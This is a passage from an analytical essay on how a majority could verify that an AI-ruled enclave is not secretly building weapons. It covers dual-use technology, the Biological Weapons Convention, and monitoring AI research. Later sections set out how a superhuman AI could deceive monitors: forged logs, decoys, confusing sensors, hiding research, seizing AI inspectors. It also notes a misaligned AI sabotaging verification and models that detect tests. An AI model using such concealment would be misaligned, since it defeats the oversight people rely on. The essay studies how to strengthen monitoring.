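The majority could offer a reward to any system in the enclave that reported a violation, much as some researchers propose paying misaligned AIs to cooperate. For example, it could promise to run the informant safely on its own computers. The system would need to know about the violation, have goals different from its ruler's, be able to send a message and trust the majority to deliver the reward.

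In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities about serious wrongdoing by its users, in test scenarios where it had been told to act boldly. This is some evidence that an AI can inform on people, but not that it would inform on another AI with the same aims, or on one that could read its messages.

The ruling AI could also test its systems' loyalty in a way no dictator can, by copying them and making the copies fake offers of a reward for informing in simulations. If 999 offers in every 1,000 were tests, a system that couldn't recognise the real one would expect to gain from accepting only if the reward was worth more than 999 times the penalty for failing a test. The ruler could then delete or retrain any system that accepted too readily. It could also send the majority false informants with invented stories like Curveball's, to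 waste inspections or make later warnings less credible.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a rule that AI systems working as engineers be trained to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. People could remove this training, but the people involved might then report each other. An enclave with no people would lack that safeguard. The majority could instead insist that AI systems it had trained run the most sensitive plants. These systems would be closer to resident inspectors than to informants, and would work only if the enclave couldn't alter or deceive them.

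### Reading the enclave's records

Internal records can expose a lie without anyone confessing. Hoffman (2010) published Soviet documents showing that top leaders debated how to cover up the biological weapons programme while the British and American governments were protesting about it. The documents would have been decisive in 1990, but the public first saw them about 20 years later.

An enclave's records would include the AI systems themselves, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that studying them could be far more useful than interviewing them. But the ruling AI would have to let the majority study its mind, which would help the majority predict and defeat it. The records would also have to be complete. In Sverdlovsk, the KGB could destroy hospital files, but Meselson's team could still interview the victims' families. If an AI deleted its records, inspectors might have no independent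 witnesses.

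## Telling weapons research from civilian research

A majority that obtained every file in an enclave would still have to work out what the research was for. A laboratory studying how a virus gets into the lungs may be looking for a treatment or a weapon, and its notes could look much the same for months either way. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, but this overlap makes monitoring much harder in some fields than in others.

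### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference between weapons research and civilian research with two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use, and *integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

Distinguishability, or how easily military technology can be told apart from civilian technology, depends on what the equipment looks like, how far military and civilian production overlap, whether armed forces deploy it differently from civilians, and how long conversion takes. Warships are easy to distinguish because they carry heavy guns and armour, and converting a merchant ship takes a lot of work. Drones are hard to distinguish because many military models look like civilian ones. Integration depends on how many uses a technology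 has and how cheap it is to use more of it. Nuclear technology is expensive and has few uses, whereas aircraft have many.

When military and civilian uses look alike, a monitor has to see more before it can rule out cheating. When a technology is widely used, each inspection also reveals more about things the agreement doesn't cover, so the host has more reason to refuse. An inspector in a drone factory may learn about many of the host's other drones, whereas one in a uranium plant learns little about its tanks.

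Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They scored each one high or low on both properties. Some technologies changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| Military use | Range of uses | Cases | What states managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2: long-range missiles since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Limits on both |
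| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Limits on some, with intrusive inspections or a narrow ban |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Many limits, which states checked from outside or through restricted visits |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors |

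The pattern fits the theory, but the scores are historical judgements by people who already knew how the negotiations had ended. The group with the worst prospects also has only five members. The detailed histories are more persuasive than the count.

Long-range missiles became easier to monitor. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missile and space programmes, so the Americans wanted inspectors at space centres as well as missile bases. By 1971 space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known open sites, while missiles had moved into underground silos. American analysts could tell the two apart, and negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets rather than better satellites, though the Americans still needed satellites to see the silos.

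A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1970s both superpowers were developing such craft for civilian missions, which made spacecraft harder to monitor. When they discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet side wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle wasn't a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban would be impossible to verify, because some ordinary space systems had the same abilities as weapons, and that inspections could reveal too much about American systems. Three rounds of talks on a ban failed between 1978 and 1989.

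These governments signed the SALT II and INF missile treaties during the same years, so mutual hostility can't fully explain the failure. But they may also have wanted the weapons. The United States was developing its own anti-satellite missile and used it to destroy one of its old satellites in 1985.

Biological weapons, cyber weapons and drones are all in the worst group, the technologies that are both widely used and hard to distinguish as military or civilian, and a majority would have to worry about all three in an enclave. Vaynman and Volpe left out components and means of production, such as semiconductors, powerful computers and industrial manufacturing, but they say that these would mostly fall in the same group. Although states have rarely had much reason to limit components and means of production by treaty, a majority watching an enclave would.

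An enclave could also make it hard to recognise weapons that are now easy to recognise. Warships are easy to recognise partly because shipyards build them differently from cargo ships, and missiles partly because armies keep them on military bases. A single AI with general-purpose robots could build anything in any factory and might have no separate army. The majority could respond by writing into the agreement rules that keep civilian technology distinct from weapons. For example, the enclave could promise to launch satellites only from open pads, so that any rocket in a silo would be a violation. This would work only where the enclave could meet its civilian needs while following such rules.

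### Why biology is the hard case

Vaccine makers grow microbes in tanks, concentrate them and preserve them for storage, and a weapons plant would do much the same. Some vaccine research requires the dangerous microbe itself, to test whether the vaccine protects against it. The products can also overlap, since doctors treat muscle spasms by injecting tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known.

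The Biological Weapons Convention bans any microbe or toxin whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification. It doesn't list forbidden germs, so nobody can escape the ban by inventing a new one. But the same flask can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what its owner intends to do with it, so an inspector can't establish a violation just by identifying the contents. The convention also bans developing and producing biological weapons but doesn't mention research.

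In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and trade secrets at risk. Supporters thought visits would at least deter some cheating and give governments a way to pursue suspicions. Several other countries disliked parts of the text, especially those on export controls, but the American refusal ended the talks.

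The objection combined both problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe. In biology, perhaps no level of access is both useful to inspectors and acceptable to the host.

The members put verification back on the agenda in 2022 and set up a working group that decides by consensus. The group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 the group had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of its draft, including almost all of a list of subjects for later talks on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding".

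The talks may be further from success than the percentage suggests. None of the agreed text binds anyone until the members accept the whole document, and the hardest disputes remain. Even full agreement on verification would only create another group to discuss it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes disagreement over whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding, a point the United States had raised. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that countries are deeply divided over export controls. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, and a review conference follows in 2027.

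### Capability, purpose and intention

A monitor can try to establish three things about the enclave. *Capability* is what the enclave could make with its equipment, materials and knowledge, and how soon. *Purpose* is what a particular activity is for. *Intention* is what the AI plans to do, including whether it would ever use a weapon.

The capability to make weapons leaves the most evidence, because inspectors can count machines and measure materials, but this evidence is also the least incriminating, since any advanced industry could make some weapons. Inspectors have to infer purpose from how the parts of an activity fit together. For example, a plant that makes a dangerous microbe, a workshop that makes sprayers and a team that studies wind over cities each have innocent explanations, but these are much less likely if all three report to the same office.

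Intention leaves the least evidence and can change without any physical change in the enclave. An AI might intend to keep the peace this year and change its mind next year because the majority elected a hostile government. If inspectors could prove that it had no plan to build weapons, that proof could go out of date even while their count of centrifuges stayed accurate.

An activity may also have more than one purpose. Governments have built nuclear industries partly for electricity and partly to keep the option of a bomb, and officials in the same government have disagreed about which mattered more. An AI could build a vaccine plant that earned money from exports and would also be useful in a war. If inspectors asked whether the plant was for trade or for war, the AI could truthfully answer "both". The majority would then do better to decide whether the plant's capability was acceptable,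 whatever the AI intended.

### Indirect tests of purpose

An inspector who can't see a purpose directly can check whether an activity makes sense as the civilian project it claims to be.

One test compares what a factory makes with what its owners declare. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to determine which of some 7,000 German factories were making arms. Their orders were to distinguish machines for general use from those especially intended for war production, but many machines were suited to both. Vaynman and Volpe cite the firm Rheinmetall, which made artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits to check that factories hadn't switched to making arms.

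The test worked on Iraq's biological programme. UN inspectors estimated that Iraqi hospitals used about 200 kg of bacterial growth medium a year. The health ministry had imported about 40 tonnes, enough for 200 years, and Iraq couldn't account for much of it. In July 1995, a month before Hussein Kamil defected, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

Smaller mismatches are harder to interpret. Suppose a medicine plant buys enough raw material for 50 batches a year and ships 40. If one batch in ten normally fails, a plant that diverts nothing would lose about five a year, but it would lose ten or more in about 2.5% of years. Among 200 such plants, about five would lose that many every year. A plant that secretly diverted three batches would typically report about eight losses, and a plant that diverts nothing has at least that many in 12% of years. The test therefore works well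 for detecting an operation on the scale of Iraq's but poorly for a small one.

Another test is whether anyone buys what a factory makes. A factory without customers may have another purpose. But some governments pay companies to keep vaccine plants ready for epidemics, and new factories often run for years before they find buyers. The test would be especially weak in an enclave, where the AI might supply nearly everything to itself. It would work better for exports, because the majority would know what it had bought. A weapons programme can also pass the test by making something people want, as Biopreparat did with its medicines.

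Unexplained secrecy is probably the least reliable clue to weapons research, though it is the most tempting. In 1999 and 2000, the American Defense Department secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, to find out how easily a hostile group could do the same. The plant grew only harmless bacteria. Newspapers revealed the project in September 2001, about six weeks after the United States had rejected the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The government said that the work was defensive and legal, which may well be true. But a foreign intelligence agency that had found the plant before the newspapers did could have taken it for part of a weapons program, because it was hidden and run by the military.

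Even an honest enclave would have reasons for secrecy, so a refusal is more informative when it departs from the enclave's usual practice. If the AI lets inspectors into 30 chemical plants but not the 31st, they can reasonably ask how that plant differs. An AI that expected this question could make its refusals look random, or also keep inspectors out of a few harmless plants.

### Research leaves less to find

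These tests all rely on a factory's purchases and output, but research comes earlier and may involve neither. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs worked with desk calculators and punched-card machines, so an enclave would hardly need to enlarge its data centres to design a simple bomb.

The limits of simulation help a monitor. The United States has maintained its nuclear arsenal without explosive tests since 1992, partly by simulating the weapons on supercomputers, but it could check those simulations against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. An enclave designing its first advanced weapon would have no such data of its own.

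Biological results are even harder to predict by computation. According to CBW Events, the chairman of the convention's working group opened the August 2026 session by pointing to reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature. In one such project in 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs and 16 worked, so designs from such a model still have to be tested in a laboratory.

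A monitor that can't detect theoretical work might still detect experiments, depending on the weapon. An enclave would have to run many flight trials to develop a new missile, and outsiders could see them, but it could test microbes in one sealed room. More accurate models would also reduce the number of experiments needed, and nobody knows how far an advanced AI could reduce it.

### One short step from a weapon

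A country has a *latent capability* when its lawful industry would let it build a weapon quickly. Japan is the usual example. It legally holds more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about a thousand weapons by the IAEA's measure, and the agency has found no sign that any of it has gone to military use. But if Japan had secretly prepared everything else, it could turn some of this plutonium into weapon parts within weeks.

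In 1968, as the United States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful nuclear programmes would be the closest to a bomb. The treaty still allowed them to produce plutonium and enriched uranium, as long as inspectors could watch.

Inspections of a latent capability can also help the host. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their industrial secrets, but they also saw that letting Moscow check that they were not building a bomb would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack. An enclave with advanced industry and no secret weapons program might accept inspections for the same reason. However, nuclear inspections suited West Germany because they revealed little about its ordinary army, and inspections of an enclave's computers or robot factories would reveal much more.

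A monitor that finds only lawful industry still has to estimate how soon the enclave could use it to build a weapon. An annual inspection can give plenty of warning if the enclave is five years from a weapon, but an enclave two weeks away could have one long before the next visit. The majority can lengthen the warning time by limiting the lawful industry itself. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took this approach, which didn't require the negotiators to agree about why Iran wanted enriched uranium. It capped Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks so that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, up from two or three months.

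An enclave would object that such limits punish it for violations it hasn't committed, and that any industry advanced enough to make it rich would also bring it close to being able to build some weapon. The complaint is fair, and the majority would probably have to offer trade or guaranteed supplies in exchange for the limits. Limits would also be hard to write for biology, where a good medical laboratory may already have most of what a weapons laboratory needs.

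### Monitoring thought and software

The closest existing work on verifying research concerns AI itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments that had banned research into more powerful AI could check that nobody was doing it. It lists 28 methods for finding secret projects, supervising declared laboratories, checking how known chips are used and stopping dangerous models from spreading. All are proposals, and several need years of development. None is meant for weapons design, but the problem is similar because both kinds of research can consist of little more than thinking and running software.

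The first difficulty is that AI research can be done in small experiments, which are hard to find. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical advances behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Few people own that many, but Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues proposed a limit of 16 chips, which is designed to stop large training runs but would still allow much of this research.

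Larger experiments are easier to find. Many ideas that do well in small trials fail at full scale, so advancing AI eventually takes a lot of chips. One of the methods Scher rates most highly is therefore to review the code of large training runs for undeclared techniques. A secret group could still invent a technique on hidden chips, but it would risk discovery by using it on monitored ones. A weapons programme, however, does not need monitored chips unless its simulations are very large.

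For declared laboratories, Scher favours automatic checks. An AI reviewer could read all the code and experiment logs and report only possible violations. Laboratories could also register their plans in advance. If inspectors found an unregistered experiment, the laboratory couldn't easily claim to have misunderstood the rules, because evading registration would itself be a flagrant violation.

Monitors could also read records of AI systems' work, including the instructions they receive, the tools they use and the answers they give. AI companies already screen their own systems this way for prohibited uses. Scher sees two serious problems: an AI could disguise forbidden work as something harmless, and running a model takes so few chips that monitoring would be of little use unless it covered nearly all of them. Recording only a chip's power and memory use would be less intrusive, but monitors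 couldn't easily tell permitted research from forbidden research using that data.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most effective methods against secret projects. Today both can focus on people, because perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to advance AI. When AI systems do the research, a secret project needs only computers, and copies of an AI are much harder to find than human experts. Scher notes that constant surveillance of AIs that do research would raise fewer moral and legal objections than constant surveillance of human researchers. That might make monitoring easier inside the majority's own companies, but in an enclave the AI would have to consent to the surveillance.

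Scher is uncertain how well governments could verify restrictions on AI research. Verification seems even harder in an enclave, because there might be no independent companies to audit and no courts to issue warrants.

### Science the majority can't follow

All these methods assume that the reviewer can recognise weapons research. An AI far better at science than most people might work with concepts that nobody outside the territory understood. Inspectors with complete access to its notes could still be unable to tell a theory of plant growth from the first step towards a weapon. The AI could offer to explain, but the inspectors would then be relying on the AI they were there to check.

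The usual reply is that a monitor can limit inputs and effects without understanding the research in between. The majority could cap the enclave's electricity, chips and rare materials, and forbid large explosions, long flights and the release of living things across the border. Inspectors would need to understand only the measurements. Scher similarly suggests testing AI models for improvements that their declared chips and methods can't explain.

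Input limits work only if the people who set them know which inputs matter. In 1937 a committee of excellent scientists listing the raw materials of war would have chosen steel, oil and nitrates, and would have had no reason to include uranium, which industry used mainly to colour glass and pottery. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938, and less than seven years later a uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima. An AI that made a similar discovery might need an input that the majority had never thought to limit.

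Broader limits would leave fewer gaps. A cap on the enclave's total electricity and machinery would restrict many weapons that nobody had yet imagined, although it would restrict lawful industry just as much. But energy limits can't limit the damage a weapon does. A uranium bomb releases energy already stored in the metal, and a germ multiplies using energy from its victims, so a small effort inside the enclave could cause enormous harm outside it.

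Limits on effects have the opposite weakness. They can cover a weapon that works by unknown principles, but only once it has had a measurable effect. Such limits are useful if the AI has to test the weapon first and the tests are visible, but much less useful if the first visible effect is the attack.

Tests for unexplained progress could give an earlier warning, but Scher accepts that they can only justify a closer look. Nobody can yet predict precisely how capable a model should be, and some models detect when people are testing them. An AI with a secret scientific lead could also avoid revealing it in the tests or in the goods it exported. The majority would then have to decide whether an apparent halt in the enclave's scientific progress was real.

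## AI-assisted monitors against superhuman concealment

An AI that could fake a halt in its own research could presumably also forge accounts and stage a convincing site for inspectors, perhaps better than any government has. The majority would have its own AIs to look for the fakes. Nobody has seen one advanced AI try to hide a weapons programme from another, so the evidence comes from military deception, computer security and an older debate about whether nuclear forces can stay hidden.

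### What each side starts with

The majority has far more money, computers and instruments, and it can watch the enclave from many directions at once. It needs only one good piece of evidence, so the enclave has to hide every trace.

The enclave's main advantage is that it knows what it is hiding. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) point out in *Military Deception* that a side planning a deception can model its own forces completely, while its opponent has to work from data that may be noisy, incomplete or false. The enclave also chooses when and where to work, and it could study the monitor's habits for years before starting.

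Geist and Blumenthal argue that deception hasn't dominated warfare, despite its appeal, because people have mostly done it haphazardly. The British planners who persuaded Germany to expect the 1944 invasion at Calais instead of Normandy worked "much in the manner of college students perpetrating a hoax". Commanders have also hesitated to divert resources from fighting to deception. Neither reason would apply to an AI that planned its deceptions systematically and had no war to fight.

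It could also put a lot of labour into them. Scher and Thiergart cite a source that describes today's most capable cyber operations as comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. They suggest that once AIs match human experts, a state's most important operations could involve something more like 100,000 AIs. A territory with 1% of the world's resources could probably support that.

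### How far a 99 to 1 advantage goes

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the enclave could make up for being small. Give the majority 99 units of resources and the enclave 1. The majority spends a share *f* of its resources on finding, the enclave spends a share *h* on hiding, and undoing one unit of hiding costs *c* units of finding. The majority can undo all the hiding if

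99f ≥ ch, or c ≤ 99f/h.

If both sides spend the same share of their money, the majority keeps its advantage until *c* reaches 99. But the majority has many other uses for its money. If it spends 1% on finding while the enclave spends 10% on hiding, it loses its advantage when *c* is about 10. If the shares are 0.5% and 50%, it loses its advantage when *c* is about 1.

The value of *c* depends on what inspectors have to establish. Suppose the enclave puts up an empty shed for $10,000, and inspectors spend $50,000 to confirm that it is empty. Then *c* is 5. If the enclave puts another $10,000 of odd machinery in each shed, and it costs $2 million in expert work to show that the machinery is harmless, *c* rises to 100. The majority could then fall behind even if it matched the enclave's share.

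A ban on machines of unapproved design would bring *c* down again, and so would cheap screening. If a $1,000 heat scan ruled out nine in ten empty sheds, the average cost of clearing an empty shed would fall from $50,000 to $6,000, and *c* would fall from 5 to 0.6. The enclave might respond by heating the empty sheds.

The model leaves out a lot. The enclave would first use the hiding places that take the fewest resources, so *c* wouldn't stay constant. Without access, the majority can't uncover some secrets no matter how many resources it uses, such as a weapon design in the AI's own memory. On the other hand, the majority doesn't have to clear every shed, since finding weapons work in one would be enough.

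### One leak is enough, if the sensors fail separately

Suppose a weapons programme gives the majority *n* chances to notice it, and each chance succeeds with probability *q*. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 200 sensors that each have a 2% chance of detection, the total chance is 98%. The main reason for optimism about a rich monitor is that it can reach a high detection rate with instruments that nearly always fail. But if better concealment cut each sensor's chance to 0.2%, the total would drop to 33%, and the majority would need about 1,950 sensors to get back to 98%. At these low rates, making each trace ten times harder to notice means the majority needs about ten times as many sensors.

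The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enclave has found a trick that defeats all 200 sensors, perhaps because the sensors run the same software. The detection probability then falls to 88%, and adding more sensors of the same type can never raise it above 90%.

Buying different kinds of sensor works better than buying more of one kind. If there is a 30% chance that the enclave has a trick that defeats all 200 sensors, the overall chance of detection is 69%. If the majority instead buys 50 sensors of each of four kinds, and the enclave needs a separate trick for each kind, the chance of detection is 91%.

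The IAEA already relies on several kinds of evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that combining them makes violations detectable in practice, and cites the agency's discoveries in Iran and North Korea. North Korea supports the argument well, because laboratory samples contradicted the official accounts. Iran is a weaker example, because the first public lead on Natanz came from an exile group.

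*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar mix for finding hidden data centres, including infrared images, suppliers' documents and social media posts. These sources should fail for different reasons, since clouds can block a satellite's view but don't affect a supplier's invoices. They could still fail together if the majority used one AI to analyse them all and that AI made a mistake. A majority with independent sensors would therefore also want independent analysts, perhaps AIs from different developers that couldn't see each other's conclusions.

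### When both sides spend more

If an enclave and a majority distrusted each other, both might keep increasing their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask which side gains when an attacker and a defender both scale up. They study invasions and cyberattacks, not hidden weapons, but their argument applies to any defender trying to close gaps before an attacker uses them.

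In their model of cyberattacks, a system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

A × (1 − D/N),

as long as neither side has found them all. The flaws could equally be gaps in a monitoring system, with the enclave as the attacker. Suppose there are 10,000 gaps and the majority always finds 99 times as many as the enclave. If the enclave finds 10 and the majority 990, about nine usable gaps remain. If both work five times as hard, about 25 remain. If both work ten times as hard, the majority has closed 9,900 gaps and only about one remains. Even then, the enclave has nearly two chances in three of having at least one.

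Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Extra effort helps the attacker while most gaps are open and helps the defender once it has closed nearly all of them. The defender's 99 to 1 advantage therefore guarantees very little if there are many possible ways to hide.

They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. For a monitor, these would be:

- Full coverage of a hiding place stops the enclave from using it.
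- With enough resources, the majority can cover every hiding place.
- With fewer resources, it leaves at least some of them open.
- The enclave succeeds if it can use even one, and fails if it can use none.

The last two would probably hold for an enclave that needed a single weapon. The first holds for a uranium plant, which inspectors could recognise, but may fail for a medical laboratory, where they could watch forbidden work without recognising it. The second is plausible for buildings in a small territory but much less so for software, because the enclave can keep creating new places to put it.

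Missile defence is a case where the second condition fails. Suppose a ship fires three interceptors at every incoming missile, and each has a 50% chance of hitting. One missile in eight gets through. If every missile that gets through hits the ship, an attack with eight missiles scores one hit on average, and an attack with 800 scores 100, even though the ship has fired 100 times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fill the air with enough interceptors to block every path.

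A majority that had to check every parcel or computing job separately would be in the ship's position. If both sides grew at the same rate, the proportion of parcels or jobs that slipped through would stay the same but the number would rise, and one could be enough for a weapon that spreads by itself. A monitor should therefore prefer tasks it can finish, such as watching every road across the border, to tasks that grow with the enclave's activity.

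### Asking an AI where it would hide

Under the strategy-stealing assumption, the majority can match the enclave's strategies. If that holds, the majority's AIs should be able to work out how they would hide a weapons programme themselves, then search accordingly.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives some support to this. The calculation above assumes that the two sides find gaps at random, so the gaps the majority finds are no more likely than any others to be ones the enclave has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. If the enclave finds 10 gaps and AIs that think like it find eight of the same ones, two remain instead of nine. The majority would therefore want some of its searchers to resemble the enclave's AI as closely as was safe, for instance by training them with the same methods.

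But inspectors can know how an enclave chose a hiding place without knowing where it is. Suppose an enclave has 50,000 buildings, of which 1,000 have large basements. The majority's AIs conclude that, in the enclave's place, they would put a workshop in one of these basements, chosen at random, and they are right that the enclave did this. If inspectors can search 100 buildings, knowing this raises their chance of finding the workshop from 0.2% to 10%. Understanding the strategy better can't raise it further, because the enclave chose the basement by chance, and repeating the procedure would probably pick a different one.

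The enclave could also predict that the majority would search basements, and use another kind of building. The majority would then have to widen its search back towards all 50,000, but the enclave would have to use a site it considered worse.

Choosing which places to search at random also protects the majority, because even a superhuman AI can't predict the choice. It can only make the workshop harder to recognise or use a place that isn't on the list. The best use of the majority's own AIs may therefore be to add places to the list, since a random search covers only the places listed.

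The majority could most closely copy the enclave's strategy by hiding something itself, such as sensors. The enclave can test its concealment against every sensor it knows about, but if it suspected there were others, it couldn't be sure its tests had covered everything.

### Evidence that is expensive to fake

An AI can write a false maintenance log, produce a realistic video or invent a plausible explanation with very little effort, and a cleverer AI will do it better. But hiding a tonne of metal or the heat from a factory takes physical work, however clever the AI is. A monitor facing a superhuman opponent should therefore give more weight to evidence tied to mass, energy and heat.

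INF Treaty inspections are a good example of the use of physical evidence. Missiles were X-rayed at the factory, and deployed missiles were checked with radiation detectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how these detectors distinguished missile types by their neutron emissions. The banned SS-20 carried three warheads and the permitted SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons, which no document or argument could change.

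*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure uranium enrichment but would find no physical traces in a data centre that distinguish a permitted computation from a prohibited one. Examining an AI's internal workings might eventually help, but these methods don't yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

Physical evidence also has weaknesses. Anyone who controls a thermometer or its cable can change the reading it sends to the monitor, so the reading is hard to fake only if the majority made the instrument and can detect tampering. Heat is also much easier to produce than to hide, so the enclave could surround a real workshop with harmless heat sources. A low reading over the whole territory can rule out heavy industry, but a hot spot doesn't prove that there is a weapons plant.

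The amount of physical evidence can also shrink. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and they consider this too little to reveal a secret data centre. They also cite an estimate that the amount of computing that chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing would need less than 0.6 MW.

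Cryptographic seals are harder to classify because they are digital, but their security depends on mathematical problems thought to be infeasible to solve. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, now the basis of most secure communication, and kept it secret for years before others published the idea. An enclave could make an equally important mathematical discovery and keep it secret, and the majority would then go on trusting sealed records that the AI could rewrite.

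Records are still worth collecting, because a false record has to agree with the physical evidence to go undetected. If a log shows that a plant made fertiliser all month, its electricity use, deliveries and waste should match. An AI could write a log to fit every measurement it knew about, so the majority should keep some measurements secret. With 20 secret measurements, each with an independent 10% chance of exposing a false log, the majority would catch it 88% of the time.

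### Deceiving sensors and AI inspectors

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops are already learning to fool an opponent's AI by changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and by feeding its computers misleading data or noise. The troops also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong, a skill the majority's inspectors would need too.

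Geist and Blumenthal describe a kind of deception that only increases the monitor's confusion, without making it believe anything false. Their example is a computer-generated picture that looks like the inside of a room until the viewer tries to name anything in it. An army might surround its real equipment with decoys and false radio traffic that make equally little sense. Software for spotting fakes would be of limited use because it has to learn from genuine examples, and an opponent would provide as few as possible. Geist and Blumenthal call software that plans such deceptions a "fog of war machine".

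An enclave might protect a weapons program almost as well by confusing inspectors as by hiding it. If a third of its buildings gave off strange readings, each could be a weapons plant, and the majority would have no way to decide where to send inspectors first. But unlike an army in battle, the majority can ask the enclave to stop producing such readings, and it can write into the agreement that unexplained decoys are themselves violations.

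The same techniques can harm an honest enclave. Geist and Blumenthal expect that even sincere efforts at openness would struggle, because neither side could rule out that the other was showing it a high-tech Potemkin village. An enclave with no weapons could open every site to inspection and still fail to convince a majority that thought it capable of faking everything inspectors saw.

AI inspectors are also targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of a report by the research organisation RAND, warns that an attacker who takes over an AI guarding a network in effect gains access to the network. An enclave that gained control of the majority's main inspector could make it approve everything. Scher and Thiergart add that a misaligned AI protecting a verification system might sabotage it without outside interference if it preferred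 the violator to succeed. The majority's AIs are assumed to be aligned here, but in practice the majority would have to establish that they were.

Simple instruments are useful checks on an AI inspector because arguments can't change their readings. For example, a scale can lock a gate when a lorry is 50 kg too heavy, whatever reason anyone gives for opening it. People could also re-examine a random sample of the cases the AI had cleared. If 5% of all cleared cases had been wrongly cleared, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, although the reviewers would still have to recognise the error.

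### What AI has added so far

AI can most clearly help a monitor by examining more data than human staff could. If one person can watch ten screens, 100,000 cameras need 10,000 people on duty at all times. AIs could watch them all and read every customs form and shipping record. This matters more to the majority than to the enclave, because only the majority has too much data for people to review.

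Most work from 2025 and 2026 proposes tools or analyses their likely effects, rather than reporting how they performed in the field. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) recommends that the IAEA regularly review whether to adopt AI that flags unusual patterns, along with air, soil and water sampling over wide areas. It also proposes a joint programme of governments, inspectorates and technology companies that would offer prizes for new inspection tools and test sensors quickly. The programme would also build monitoring into new technology, for example by making manufacturing machines keep records that inspectors can audit. Such records could fill one of the largest gaps in inspecting robot factories, provided that the majority could trust the machines recording them.

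Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, interviewed senior American security officials and researchers, none of whom expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would affect international security. Their paper notes that AI systems can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. It also considers whether AI will make secrets harder to keep, and distinguishes secrets about people from secrets about nature.

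Some secrets are about people, such as what ministers said in a private meeting. An AI might reconstruct much of that from public information, because human behaviour follows patterns. This would probably help the enclave more than the majority, because the enclave can draw on centuries of records of how governments behave, while the majority would have to predict a single non-human ruler.

Secrets about nature include weapon designs and mathematical tricks, which a capable enough AI could rediscover without spying on anyone. The majority's AIs could use this ability to work out which weapons the enclave might be able to build, but they still wouldn't know whether it had built one.

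Pruet and colleagues conclude that AI could expose one side's secrets and protect the other's at the same time. An advance made inside a small data centre might uncover what a rival wants to hide, yet be "essentially impossible" for that rival to see from outside. Either the majority or the enclave could make such an advance, so the argument doesn't favour either side, but it suggests that the majority shouldn't treat better AI as a substitute for access.

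### Hunting for mock programmes

A majority could measure its detection rate by hiding mock weapons programmes and counting how many its monitors find. A separate team would design the programmes, and could build harmless imitations on the majority's own land or insert made-up traces into the data monitors receive from the enclave. The monitors shouldn't know when an exercise is under way, because people and AIs may try harder when they expect a test.

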